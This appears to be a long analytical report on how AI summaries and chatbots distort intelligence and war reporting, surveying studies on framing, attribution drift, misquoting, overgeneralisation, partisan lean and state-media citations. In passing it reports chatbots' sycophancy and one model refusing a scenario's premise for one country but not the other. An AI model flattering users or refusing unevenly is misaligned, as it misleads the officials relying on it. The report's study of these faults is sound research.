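In June 2026 an associate professor at the National Intelligence University, which teaches American intelligence staff, described a broader worry in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*: generative AI takes part in analysts' reasoning by proposing hypotheses, selecting what seems important and affecting how they frame the question. Earlier technologies, such as better sensors and faster computers, gave analysts more material but left the reasoning to people. The argument draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking takes place across people, tools and documents as well as inside individual minds.

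The professor expects several harms. Analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when time is short. Junior analysts may learn less if they consult a model instead of arguing with a mentor. Models may also push analysts toward the most common interpretation of events. This last harm is the most relevant to source optimism, because when the reporting in a file is hopeful, the most common interpretation will be hopeful too.

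The essay makes five recommendations:

1. Analysts should mark which parts of a product AI contributed and describe the prompts they used.
2. Agencies should protect dissent, devil's advocacy and other methods that make people consider alternatives.
3. Analysts should use several AI models along with human judgement, so that they don't all converge on one answer.
4. Agencies should train analysts to recognize AI's errors, biases and overconfidence.
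5. Agencies should keep audit logs, validate AI-derived judgements and review what went wrong afterwards.

The first recommendation would have helped with the ship, because a line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given officials a reason to check before the aircraft took off. Such labels may become less useful as AI spreads, since readers will stop noticing them if nearly every report carries one. A label on the whole document also does not show which claim needs checking. Attaching the note to the claim itself, with its supporting evidence, would be more useful.

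Using several models helps when they make different mistakes, but it offers less protection than it seems to. Models reading the same optimistic file may agree because the file is optimistic, and an official who took their agreement as confirmation would be counting the same evidence more than once. A devil's advocate has a better chance of catching the problem, provided they look for reports missing from the file and don't just reread the ones in it.

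The essay is a short argument with no experiment, so its claims about what AI does to analysts are predictions, which trials could test. One of its premises is that AI cannot think. It supports this partly with models' statements about themselves, which are poor evidence either way. The recommendations don't depend on that premise, because an agency would want to know which claims came from a model however well the model reasons.

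### Who decides what is slanted

If the CIA's AI tools are to compare drafts with tradecraft standards, someone has to decide what violates those standards, and the agency's own judgement on this has changed. On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantively revised because they did not meet the standards and were not "independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. Ellis led an internal review that reached the same conclusion.

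The CIA released redacted versions of three of the reports. One, from 2015, covers pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. Another, from July 2020, warns that pandemic-related shortages of contraceptives threaten economic development. The third, from October 2021, is about women who promote white violent extremism. They date from three different presidencies, including Trump's first.

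All 19 reports had been finished CIA products, so the agency had once considered them fit to publish. Reviewers in 2026 applied the agency's standards and concluded the opposite. Ratcliffe described the change as correcting a loss of rigour. A sceptic could answer that a board chosen by a president is an odd choice to judge whether analysis is free of politics. We cannot settle this from the titles alone, or tell whether the reviewers objected to the reports' findings or to the choice of subject.

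An objection to a report's findings is easier to test than an objection to its topic. If analysts wrote in 2020 that a shortage of contraceptives would slow development, a researcher can compare that claim with the evidence available then and with what happened later. Whether the CIA should have spent an analyst's week on the subject is a question of priorities, which outcomes can't settle. Accusations of bias often mix the two objections, and an AI tool could do the same. A model that flags drafts for "bias" will apply whatever definition its instructions and examples contain, and new leadership could change that definition without changing the written standards.

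If an agency removes retracted reports from the archive its models search, later summaries will not draw on them. This is desirable if the reports were wrong, but if they were accurate and merely unwelcome, their removal biases every later summary on the subject, and the analyst reading it has no way to notice.

The three released reports show that a tester who asks an agency for examples of slanted and unslanted analysis cannot assume the labels are correct. None of the reports is about the course of a war, and the CIA did not call them too hopeful.

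### No denominator

One near miss is not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the government knows how many reports AI helped to write. The number of errors is also unknown, since the public heard about this one only because people talked to CNN. As a hypothetical example, if one report was badly wrong, the error rate would be 2% if analysts circulated 50 AI-assisted reports that spring, but 0.02% if they circulated 5,000. People also make errors without AI, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons showed, so a fair comparison would need the error rate for unaided reports too.

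Secrecy affects which cases become public as well as how many. Officials can publicize successes, and Ellis's speech is the agency's own account of its progress. Leakers usually describe failures, and they may have motives that their anonymity makes hard to judge. Neither group has much reason to mention a summary that was slightly too optimistic even though every sentence in it was true.

For that reason, the lack of public cases in which a hopeful AI summary misled an official is weak evidence that this hasn't happened. The public probably wouldn't hear of such cases even if they were common.

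Better evidence would have to come from records. The three senators asked that inspectors general have unrestricted access, examine the two reported incidents, and look for undisclosed failures of AI-enabled targeting. Raskin and Garcia asked the White House how it keeps AI prompts and answers, which they argue are presidential records under a 1978 law. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives advises federal agencies to keep AI material when staff rely on it for decisions or official business. But each agency decides for itself whether a chatbot query is a record or a personal convenience, and an analyst's quick request for a summary could easily be treated as a convenience and not kept.

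If an agency had kept the source documents, the prompts and the model's first drafts, an inspector general could sample its AI-assisted reports and compare drafts with final versions, as the Central Command investigators did. The sample would have to include reports that caused no trouble, because a hopeful slant is most likely to have gone unnoticed in those.

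## Experiments on what summaries keep, drop and add

An inspector general would need secret files to compare an agency's AI summaries with their sources. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison with public text, mostly BBC articles, medical research and American political news. Very little of this text is about war, so the studies are better evidence of the kinds of changes models make than of how often those changes appear in crisis summaries.

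### Framing in one-sentence summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from 27 summarization systems and examined whether each one favored a particular interpretation of the event. For one article, a BBC journalist wrote that, according to a study, donkey and buffalo meat was on sale in South Africa as burgers and sausages. One system's summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" and left out that the claim came from a study.

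A jury of three models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano) voted on whether each summary was framed, and an expert labelled 320 of the summaries by hand as a check. The expert found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the jury labelled framed and in 16.3% of those it labelled unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two rates to correct the jury's totals. For example, if the jury labels 60% of a set as framed, the corrected rate is 0.6 × 77.8% + 0.4 × 16.3%, or about 53%.

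That is roughly the rate they report for journalists' own summaries of political news, the most heavily framed topic. Health and science had the lowest human rate, at 31%, with conflict and crime in between. Large models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded the human rates, and nearly all of them did on political news. Smaller, older systems often fell below the human rates, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey much interpretation. Systems trained on the BBC's own summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their counterparts without that training.

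The label is yes or no, so "hopes of a ceasefire grow" and "fears of a collapse mount" would both count as framed. The study is therefore evidence that large models add interpretation, but not that this interpretation is optimistic. It also applies the same correction to all 27 systems, so if the jury tends to mistake fluent writing for framing, the large models will appear to add more framing than they do.

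Language models used as judges can disagree widely about war coverage. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) compared how several models labeled the political leaning of BBC and Guardian articles on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Gemini classed 84% of the BBC's wartime coverage of Israel and Hamas as centrist, while DeepSeek classed only 35% as centrist. A slant score from a single model may therefore depend as much on the model as on the text.

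### Conclusions that grow broader

Medical researchers usually limit a conclusion to the patients they studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked whether summaries keep those limits. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion. A summary can turn a result about certain patients into a statement about patients in general, put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turn a description into a recommendation.

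Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a conclusion of one of these broad kinds. When given a simple request to summarize the abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B produced 89 summaries with such a conclusion, ChatGPT-4o 65, DeepSeek 46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31. Peters and Chin-Yee single out the Claude models because their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40, a difference that only narrowly missed significance, which weakens the case for treating the Claude models as an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

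Many of the broader summaries kept words such as "may" and "suggests", so counting hedges would not have detected the broader claims. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported those claims, and some of the claims may have been true. The models tested are also out of date, since the newest came out in early 2025.

In war reporting, the most worrying change is probably the shift from past to present tense. When a summary turns "shelling eased on Tuesday" into "shelling is easing," it presents one day's events as a trend, and a reader will take it as a hint about Wednesday. The medical rates may not apply to journalism, though, because journalists qualify their claims less than medical researchers do, so a model has fewer qualifications to remove.

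### Losing track of who said it

A summary can also omit who made a claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States and asked questions a reporter might ask. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents did not support, though few of these statements were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a document's purpose or audience without any basis, or presented a source's opinion as fact, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. For instance, a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, was stated as fact. Phrases such as "is seen as" also left out who held the view.

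One person did all the labelling, and the topic was American law and policy. Still, of the studies that compare an answer with its documents, this one is the closest to the ministry's task, because the tools worked from a mix of news and official papers in which most claims were attributed to someone.

An example from a front line shows what drift can do. Suppose a file holds three reports about Velna, an invented town on a river that government forces are trying to cross:

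1. A news agency, Tuesday morning: government forces have secured the eastern bank, according to the ministry of defence.
2. A newspaper, Tuesday afternoon: government forces now hold most of the eastern bank, according to the ministry. The newspaper could not confirm this.
3. A radio station, Tuesday evening: an aid worker in Velna says that fighting continues by the bridge and that no troops have crossed since Sunday.

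A model returns: "Government forces have secured the eastern bank at Velna, although fighting continues near the bridge."

Each half of that sentence comes from a report. But the sentence omits "according to the ministry", so it presents one party's claim about its own success as fact. It also omits the word "most" and reduces the aid worker's account, which contradicts the ministry's, to a minor qualification of the ministry's claim.

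A corrected summary would read: "The defence ministry says government forces have secured all or most of the eastern bank at Velna. No other source confirms this. An aid worker in the town says that fighting continues by the bridge and that no troops have crossed since Sunday."

The correction shows the official that the good news comes from a single source, which has an interest in it. It doesn't settle who is right, since the aid worker may not be able to see the whole bank. It is also nearly three times as long as the bad version (42 words against 15), so an official who demands a single sentence is more likely to get the bad one.

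### Quotations and moral language

An experiment with model-written news suggests that language models can change a speaker's meaning even when they use quotations. *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) gave seven models statements from ten invented interviewees on each of 31 American political topics and had them write 10,850 articles. The models could take any position but were told not to distort quotations. Between 33% and 38% of the quotations, depending on the model, still presented a left-leaning speaker as right-leaning or the reverse.

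That rate is surprisingly high. In some of the reversals, a model may have attached one interviewee's name to another's opinion. GPT-4o did the scoring. It agreed almost perfectly with two human raters, but they checked only 150 articles, all written by one model and about immigration. The models were also writing opinionated journalism, which invites more rewriting than summarizing does. Still, even a much lower rate could badly mislead an official if one of the reversed quotations came from the delegate who refuses to discuss withdrawal.

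Yoo and Shin also varied the split among the ten interviewees, from one against nine to nine against one. Most of the models leaned left when asked directly for their preferences. The models' articles partly followed the majority, but four of the seven models sided with a left-wing minority more often than with a right-wing one. When the interviewees split evenly, only 11% of the articles were neutral. If a model had a similar preference for peace deals, it would give a hopeful minority in a file more space than a gloomy one, and the slant would come from the model rather than the documents. However, results on American party politics can't show whether models have that preference.

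The same limit applies to other studies of which side a summary favours. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025) had several models summarize 20,344 articles on five American issues and found that the summaries consistently favoured Democrats, most strongly on gun control. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) reports that most of the 13 models tested gave too much space to certain views in news and tweets, and to certain sentiments in reviews. Sentiment is closer to hope than party is, but customer reviews are very different from reporting on ceasefire talks.

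Summaries can also tone down strong language. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives the example of a 2002 article in which campaign groups harshly condemned an American climate plan. A summary saying that the groups "criticized" the plan would be accurate but much milder. The paper's 60 test articles had an average of 4.3 quotations each, and Llama 3 70B's plain summaries kept an average of 1.2 of them.

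Asking the model to find the morally loaded words itself and preserve them raised the average to 4.0. But when experts in media and communication compared summaries of 24 articles, they complained of moral language in passages that had been neutral in the article in 23% of their comments on the summaries produced with this prompt, compared with under 3% for the plain summaries.

Whether a crisis summary should preserve such language depends on who used it. If a delegate calls an offer "an insult", the official needs to know, because it bears on whether the talks will survive. If a ministry says that its army has "liberated" a town, repeating the word without attribution adopts the ministry's view. The quotation studies and the TikTok study both point toward keeping the strong word and naming the speaker.

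### When the documents disagree

Reports about a war almost always contradict each other in places, and a good summary has to include those contradictions. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 100 disputed questions of the kind people argue about online. They gave three models web passages from both sides and asked for a three-paragraph report on each subject. They split each report into separate claims and counted those that one passage supported and another contradicted. A sentence that covered both sides did not count against the report. The share of one-sided claims was 51% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B.

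Liu and colleagues also calculate how strongly the documents contradict each claim:

$$\text{conflict ratio} = \frac{\text{contradicting documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{contradicting documents}}$$

The formula gives every document equal weight, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. In the ministry's file, 150 reports support the claim that the talks are making progress and 12 reports of the delegate's refusal count against it, so the ratio is 12/162, or 7%. But the 150 reports trace back to one mediator and the 12 to one delegate, so the ratio is 50% if sources are counted instead. A tester who used the formula on a raw news file would conclude that the claim was barely in dispute.

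Models make a similar mistake, as the earlier tests with reprints and repeated claims showed. Schuster and colleagues tested repetition separately from real agreement. They set a government source against social media accounts, with each source's facts in its own small table. When two different accounts agreed, the models' answers moved an average of 34 points toward the accounts' version. When one account's table appeared twice, the answers moved 30 points, so repeating an account had almost as much effect as adding a second one that agreed.

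*GraphEcho* (2026) proposes a useful design for checking, on other material, whether a model treats repeated evidence as independent evidence. In the first condition, the model sees one piece of evidence for a claim and one against. In the second, it sees the supporting piece in five different forms, and in the third, it sees five supporting pieces with distinct origins. A model that weighs evidence properly should change its answer in the third condition but not in the second.

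The effect of a source's credibility is less clear. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour official bodies, but *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites earlier work on real web pages in which models mostly followed relevance to the question and largely ignored who had published the page. The two findings are compatible because Schuster and colleagues had removed every other difference between the sources, so only the label distinguished them. Reports in a real file also differ in detail, style and relevance, so the mediator's official status may matter less there than in the experiment.

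Confident wording may also make a summary more likely to keep a claim. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models graded pairs of job-interview answers with similar content, one hedged and one confident, and all seven gave the confident answers a higher average score. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, averaging 3.74 for confident answers and 2.44 for hedged ones. If models summarize the way they grade, they would favor a ministry's flat "secured" over an aid worker's "as far as I can tell". That is a guess, since the study didn't test summarization.

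The advantage Ma found for the first article was small. Position explained between 4% and 7% of the variation on the one measure it affected. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) found that older models summarized the beginning and end of a long text more faithfully than the middle. These experiments varied a document's place in the file, not its date. In a crisis the date matters more, because an evening report often makes a morning one obsolete. A model that gave both reports equal weight would be wrong even if the file were in random order.

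### Remedies and their effects

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce these faults, with widely varying results. Giving the model a firmer instruction is the easiest to apply, but it has produced some of the worst results.

| Remedy | Tested by | What they measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to avoid inaccuracies | Peters and Chin-Yee | Broad conclusions in ChatGPT-4o's summaries of 100 medical abstracts | 65 | 80 |
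| Tell the model to hedge, attribute claims and note conflicts | Liu and colleagues | One-sided claims, GPT-5.4-Mini | 51% | 50% |
| The same instructions | Liu and colleagues | One-sided claims, Qwen3-32B | 54% | 56% |
| Point out the conflicts and have the model answer again | Liu and colleagues | Correct answers to trick questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 89.0% |
| List agreeing sources in one entry | Schuster and colleagues | Average shift toward two social media accounts, 13 models | 34 points | 6 points |
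| Retrain the model to ignore repetition, with a prompt to consider credibility | Schuster and colleagues | Shift toward a repeated claim, Gemma 3 4B | 33 points | 7 points |
| Supply a list of morally loaded words to keep | Liscio and colleagues | Experts' rating of how well the framing survived, out of 5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models, though not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more likely to draw broad conclusions. Lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing the next token, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most people using a chatbot's ordinary interface cannot change this setting, but a ministry that builds its own tool usually can.

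Instructions to attribute and hedge produced poor results, but the scoring may have hidden an improvement. A model following these instructions might write, in separate sentences, "the ministry says the bank is secure" and "an aid worker says it is not". Liu and colleagues point out that their method may count each sentence as a one-sided claim, even though together they report the dispute fairly. The corrected Velna summary could therefore score no better than the misleading one. Human readers' judgments would be a better test of this remedy than the score.

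Pointing out specific conflicts did more than general instructions. In this test, a model answered a multiple-choice question from ten web pages, checked its answer against each page, and then answered again with the conflicts listed. Where the check found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini gained just one percentage point overall. But when asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model abandoned the correct answer because more of the pages supported the wrong one. Duplicate reports in a file of war news would have the same effect, so an agency should remove them before running this check.

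Grouping reports by origin is the most promising way to do that, and it needs no change to the model. But an agency should not copy the one-entry experiment exactly. Schuster and colleagues listed two different sources together, and the models then gave their agreement very little weight. Doing the same with two real witnesses might hide corroboration that an official needs. An agency should combine only reports that share an origin, such as the two that rest on the ministry's claim about Velna, and keep the aid worker's separate.

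A summarizer should also avoid ranking sources by how often they agree with the rest. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a test that mixed a bloc of uninformative sources with truthful ones. A majority-agreement rule rewarded the bloc and gave two of the truthful sources negative scores. Another scoring rule gave those two slightly positive scores and correctly rated the bloc as having little use. In the ministry's file, a majority rule would treat the delegate as unreliable for disagreeing with 150 versions of one remark.

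**Required attribution** has some support from the TikTok study. NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, made unsupported statements in 2 of 15 answers (13%), compared with 40% for each of the other two tools. With so few answers, the gap could be due to chance, and the tools also differed in other ways. Citations can also give false reassurance if a system just adds more of them. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) controls for this by attaching a second document to every citation, whether or not it supports the claim. Comparing a system with this control shows how much of the system's score comes from citing more rather than citing correctly.

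**Requiring a minority view** would address the delegate's disappearance most directly, but asking for one in the prompt is unreliable. Huang and colleagues tested prompts on 13 models, including step-by-step instructions to represent every viewpoint in political news, and the benefit depended heavily on the model. None of their methods fixed the summaries' tone toward the people and organizations in the news. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* describes a system that combines positions before writing the summary. It turns each document into a list of positions and merges the lists by a fixed rule that keeps track of conflicts. A language model then puts the result into prose. Large models could sometimes do as well by combining the positions while they wrote, but only the separate merging step worked consistently across models.

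A rule that summaries must always include a dissenting view can also distort them, because the dissent may come from a crank or a propagandist. If 40 independent witnesses describe a ceasefire holding and one anonymous account denies it, giving the denial its own sentence would make the summary too pessimistic. The rule works best when the summary also states how many independent sources support each account and what access they had, which requires someone to have grouped the reports by origin first.

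## Audits of what chatbots say and cite about current wars

In the summary experiments, researchers supplied the documents, but an official who asks a chatbot what is happening in Ukraine doesn't know which documents it will draw on. Auditors study this situation by putting a fixed list of questions to available models and scoring the answers or the sources cited. Their questions concern real wars, which few of the summary experiments covered, but most of their scores measure which side an answer favours rather than how hopeful it is.

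### Whose account an answer resembles

In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) compared what models write about the Russia-Ukraine war with what each side's media write. They paired neutral English statements of events with Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented reference texts from news outlets and Telegram channels. They ran several models with several kinds of prompt and measured whether each output was closer in meaning to the Russian or the Ukrainian texts. They use the term "perspectival divergence" for the degree of alignment with the competing narratives.

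Suppose the neutral statement is that Russian troops entered a town on Monday, the Russian text has them "liberating" it and the Ukrainian text has them "occupying" it. Software for such comparisons typically converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a model's output is 0.3 away from the Russian text and 0.2 away from the Ukrainian one, it leans Ukrainian by 0.1. (These figures are invented.)

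Shabat and colleagues also examined how the outputs leaned, using five categories: narrative framing, emotional manipulation, the credibility of sources, appeals to group identity, and place names. Each model had its own lean and mix of techniques, which persisted across prompts, and standard measures of factual accuracy did not detect either. However, distance from one side's text is not necessarily an error, because if the Ukrainian text describes an event correctly, an accurate output will be closer to it.

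The event statements were all in English, but Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in 112 languages. Ten statements were pro-Russian and ten were pro-Ukrainian. In one pair, the first statement gave NATO's expansion substantial responsibility for the war, and the second gave it to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Chupilkin subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, so a model that averaged 15 out of 100 on the pro-Russian statements and 75 on the pro-Ukrainian ones would score −60.

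The pooled score was negative in every language, meaning the models leaned toward Ukraine. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Answers tended to be less favourable to Ukraine in the languages of countries where the public viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries).

Software produced and checked the translations, so some of the spread may reflect poor wording. A model that processes Sango poorly might also give middling ratings to both sides, which would pull the score toward zero even if the model had no bias toward Russia. Poor language ability is less likely to explain the 26-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since both languages have plenty of text online.

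Older models leaned the same way. *“The architect of the invasion” vs. “a symbol of resilience”* (Roman and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude as they were in November 2024. The chatbots mostly shared the emphasis, tone and moral judgements of American and European news organizations, presenting Russia as the aggressor and Ukraine as the victim. They did poorly at putting Russian government propaganda in context. *BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) had five models of that generation or earlier score the sentiment of paired statements that were identical except that one named Russia and the other Ukraine. Each model's average score was more positive for Ukraine. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

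Roman and colleagues also tried prompts that gave the user a Russian or a Ukrainian identity. With both identities, the answers resembled American and European coverage more closely. This suggests that the chatbots were not tailoring answers to what they assumed each nationality wanted to hear, since that should have moved the answers for Russian users toward Moscow's account.

### Swapping the countries

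A lean toward Ukraine may reflect the facts of the war, since Russia did invade. Country-swap tests control for this by changing only the countries' names and keeping the facts the same. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses 61 scenarios of war crimes, aggression and other violations of international law, set in the future and in places with generic names such as "Eastville". Each scenario has two versions, one in which country A attacks country B and one in which B attacks A. Seven open-weight models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target.

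A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each of 5,600 pairs. It scored their differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame from 0 to 3 each, for a maximum total of 15. Any two long answers differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues used fictional countries and uncontested pairs such as France and Germany as a baseline. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the baseline countries. The gap between the two groups ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B and came mostly from wording, blame and severity. China and Taiwan had the highest average score (5.3), followed by Russia and Ukraine (5.2), while Greece and Turkey had one of the lowest (3.1).

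Part of the unevenness came from models rejecting the scenario's premise. In 22% of the pairs involving countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for one country but not the other. An official asking it about an attack might therefore get an analysis or a denial, depending on which country was the attacker.

Plausibility may explain some of this. An invasion of China by Taiwan is much harder to believe than the reverse, and Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge may affect the answers. Plausibility should make no difference to a legal question about stipulated facts. But a forecaster should treat the two invasions differently, so a country-swap test would be a bad way to score probabilities.

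The same study tested whether models shift their answers toward a user's country when the user states their nationality. Answers often changed, but the net tilt toward the user's country was tiny (0.03 to 0.12) and statistically significant for only one model. Nationality may be a weak clue to what someone wants to hear, whereas an official who writes "we badly need these talks to succeed" gives a much stronger one.

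### What the chatbots cite

Other audits examine the links that chatbots cite. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a Washington policy institute that argues for a hard line against America's adversaries. Its *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with about 180 questions in October and November 2025. The questions covered Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, with one neutral wording and two slanted ones, and all ended with "Cite your sources." The researchers asked each question in a new chat so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

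The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) found that 57% of the chatbots' answers cited state-aligned media. Wikipedia was the most cited source, with 556 citations, and Al Jazeera came third with 228. The chatbots also cited Al Jazeera for 65% of the Gaza questions worded in Israel's favour. For neutral questions about Ukraine, they cited Russia's TASS news agency or the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Kremlin material, 20% of the time. FDD attributes the reliance on state media more to access than to politics. State media are usually free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' software.

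FDD's experts decided which outlets were state-aligned. They included Al Jazeera because the Qatari government provides most of its funding and members of the ruling family run it, and they left out the BBC, which they consider editorially free. Treating Al Jazeera as independent would lower the figure, probably by a lot. FDD published its data, so a critic can redo the count with a different list.

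The list also includes Chinese embassies and China's foreign ministry. One of FDD's neutral questions was "What is China's position on the Ukraine war?", and the foreign ministry is an obvious place to look for the answer. A citation count gives that link the same weight as Claude's link to a Pravda site for casualty figures.

When FDD asked which areas of Gaza the Israeli military controlled, ChatGPT answered "more than 50%" and linked to articles that gave 70% and 81%. FDD calls the disparity a serious factual divergence. But the 70% referred to "no-go zones" and the 81% included areas under displacement orders, so the three figures measure different things. An official would need to know how each was defined before deciding which figure was wrong.

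The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found a lower rate with a narrower category. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 prompts in five languages on five topics related to the Ukraine war, including peace talks, and 18% of the responses cited Russian state-attributed sources, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Questions slanted toward Russia brought up these sources more often, much as a hopeful search query brings up hopeful reports. Some of the chatbots had trouble recognizing state material once another website had republished it.

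Public broadcasters have run the largest audit of AI answers about news, though it was not limited to wars. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 member broadcasters and other public media in 18 countries checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the participants, said in a statement also titled *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of the answers.

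The percentages are a poor guide to current models because broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences and the answers date from mid-2025. The kinds of error are more useful, and a companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists overconfident tone, sycophancy, and wrong attribution of syndicated stories. Wrong attribution would make it harder for an official to notice that several reports have one origin.

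### Training, retrieval or the question

An auditor who sees only questions and answers cannot tell where a slant came from. More controlled studies show that each suspected cause can produce a slant.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much Chinese state media appears in training text. In CulturaX, an open training dataset, 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents closely matched articles that the state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. After the researchers trained Llama 2 on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

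Post-training can also give a model a preference between countries. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after post-training, asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in matched scenarios. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China before post-training, but afterwards favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region, although with so few models this could be due to chance.

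Bladon and Bent's title overstates the conflict with Waight and colleagues. A model may absorb a preference from its training text but reveal it in multiple-choice answers only after post-training, and Bladon and Bent say they cannot rule this out.

Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, used equivalent Russian and Ukrainian prompts to have a model analyse the same Ukrainian civil society document, and got substantially different political conclusions. Retrieval also differs between products. When FDD repeated its Gaza questions through the developer interface (API), Al Jazeera appeared for 45% of them, compared with 70% in the ordinary chat window. A ministry that builds its own tool therefore can't assume that an audit of the consumer product applies to that tool.

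The amount one side publishes is a poor predictor of which side a model favors. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state-media articles, contains about 50 times as much English-language material from Russia as from Ukraine, and the Russian material supplies 95% to 99% of the extracted facts on most topics concerning Crimea. Yet Chupilkin's three models sided with Ukraine in every language, presumably because they were trained on far more than state media. A search of an archive containing only state media would find little besides the material of the side that publishes more.

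None of this shows whether following the dominant sources was a mistake, because that requires a benchmark to check the answers against. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) used prices on the betting site Polymarket for 65 questions about territory, such as whether Russia would capture a certain city by a certain date. Adding English-language news and related material raised the models' average overestimate of the chance of Russian capture, relative to the market, from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points. When this material moved a forecast toward capture, it moved it in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the tilt toward capture in all three models that received them, but did not always make the forecasts more accurate.

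The error rate looks worse than it is. Only 3 of the 65 questions ended in a capture, and the price of an event that never happens tends to fall as the deadline approaches. Many upward pushes would have been wrong whatever the news reported, so 50% is too low a benchmark for the error rate expected by chance.

Models' answers generally favor Ukraine on who is to blame, but here the English material made Russian gains look likelier. The comparison is loose because Khandoga and colleagues used different models from Chupilkin, but it suggests that a model's answers can favor a side without predicting its success. An audit that finds a pro-Ukrainian lean therefore gives little reason to expect overly optimistic forecasts about Ukraine.

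### When the midpoint is wrong

A score of zero on Chupilkin's scale means that a model agrees equally with both belligerents, which is not necessarily the correct result. An article in the Kyiv Independent argues that models are not being objective, and give cover to the aggressor, when they treat a documented war of aggression as a matter of "different perspectives."

On questions of fact, giving both sides equal weight can mislead readers. Euronews (2026) reported that the research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions tied to Russian disinformation, including whether the Bucha massacre was staged. An answer that gave equal weight to both accounts of Bucha would look balanced but be badly misleading. Reporting the midpoint between two claims also rewards the side that makes a more extreme claim. Suppose one army admits to killing 10 civilians, the other side says 90, and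 hospital records support 80. The midpoint is 50. If the first army then denies killing anyone, the midpoint falls to 45, although the evidence hasn't changed.

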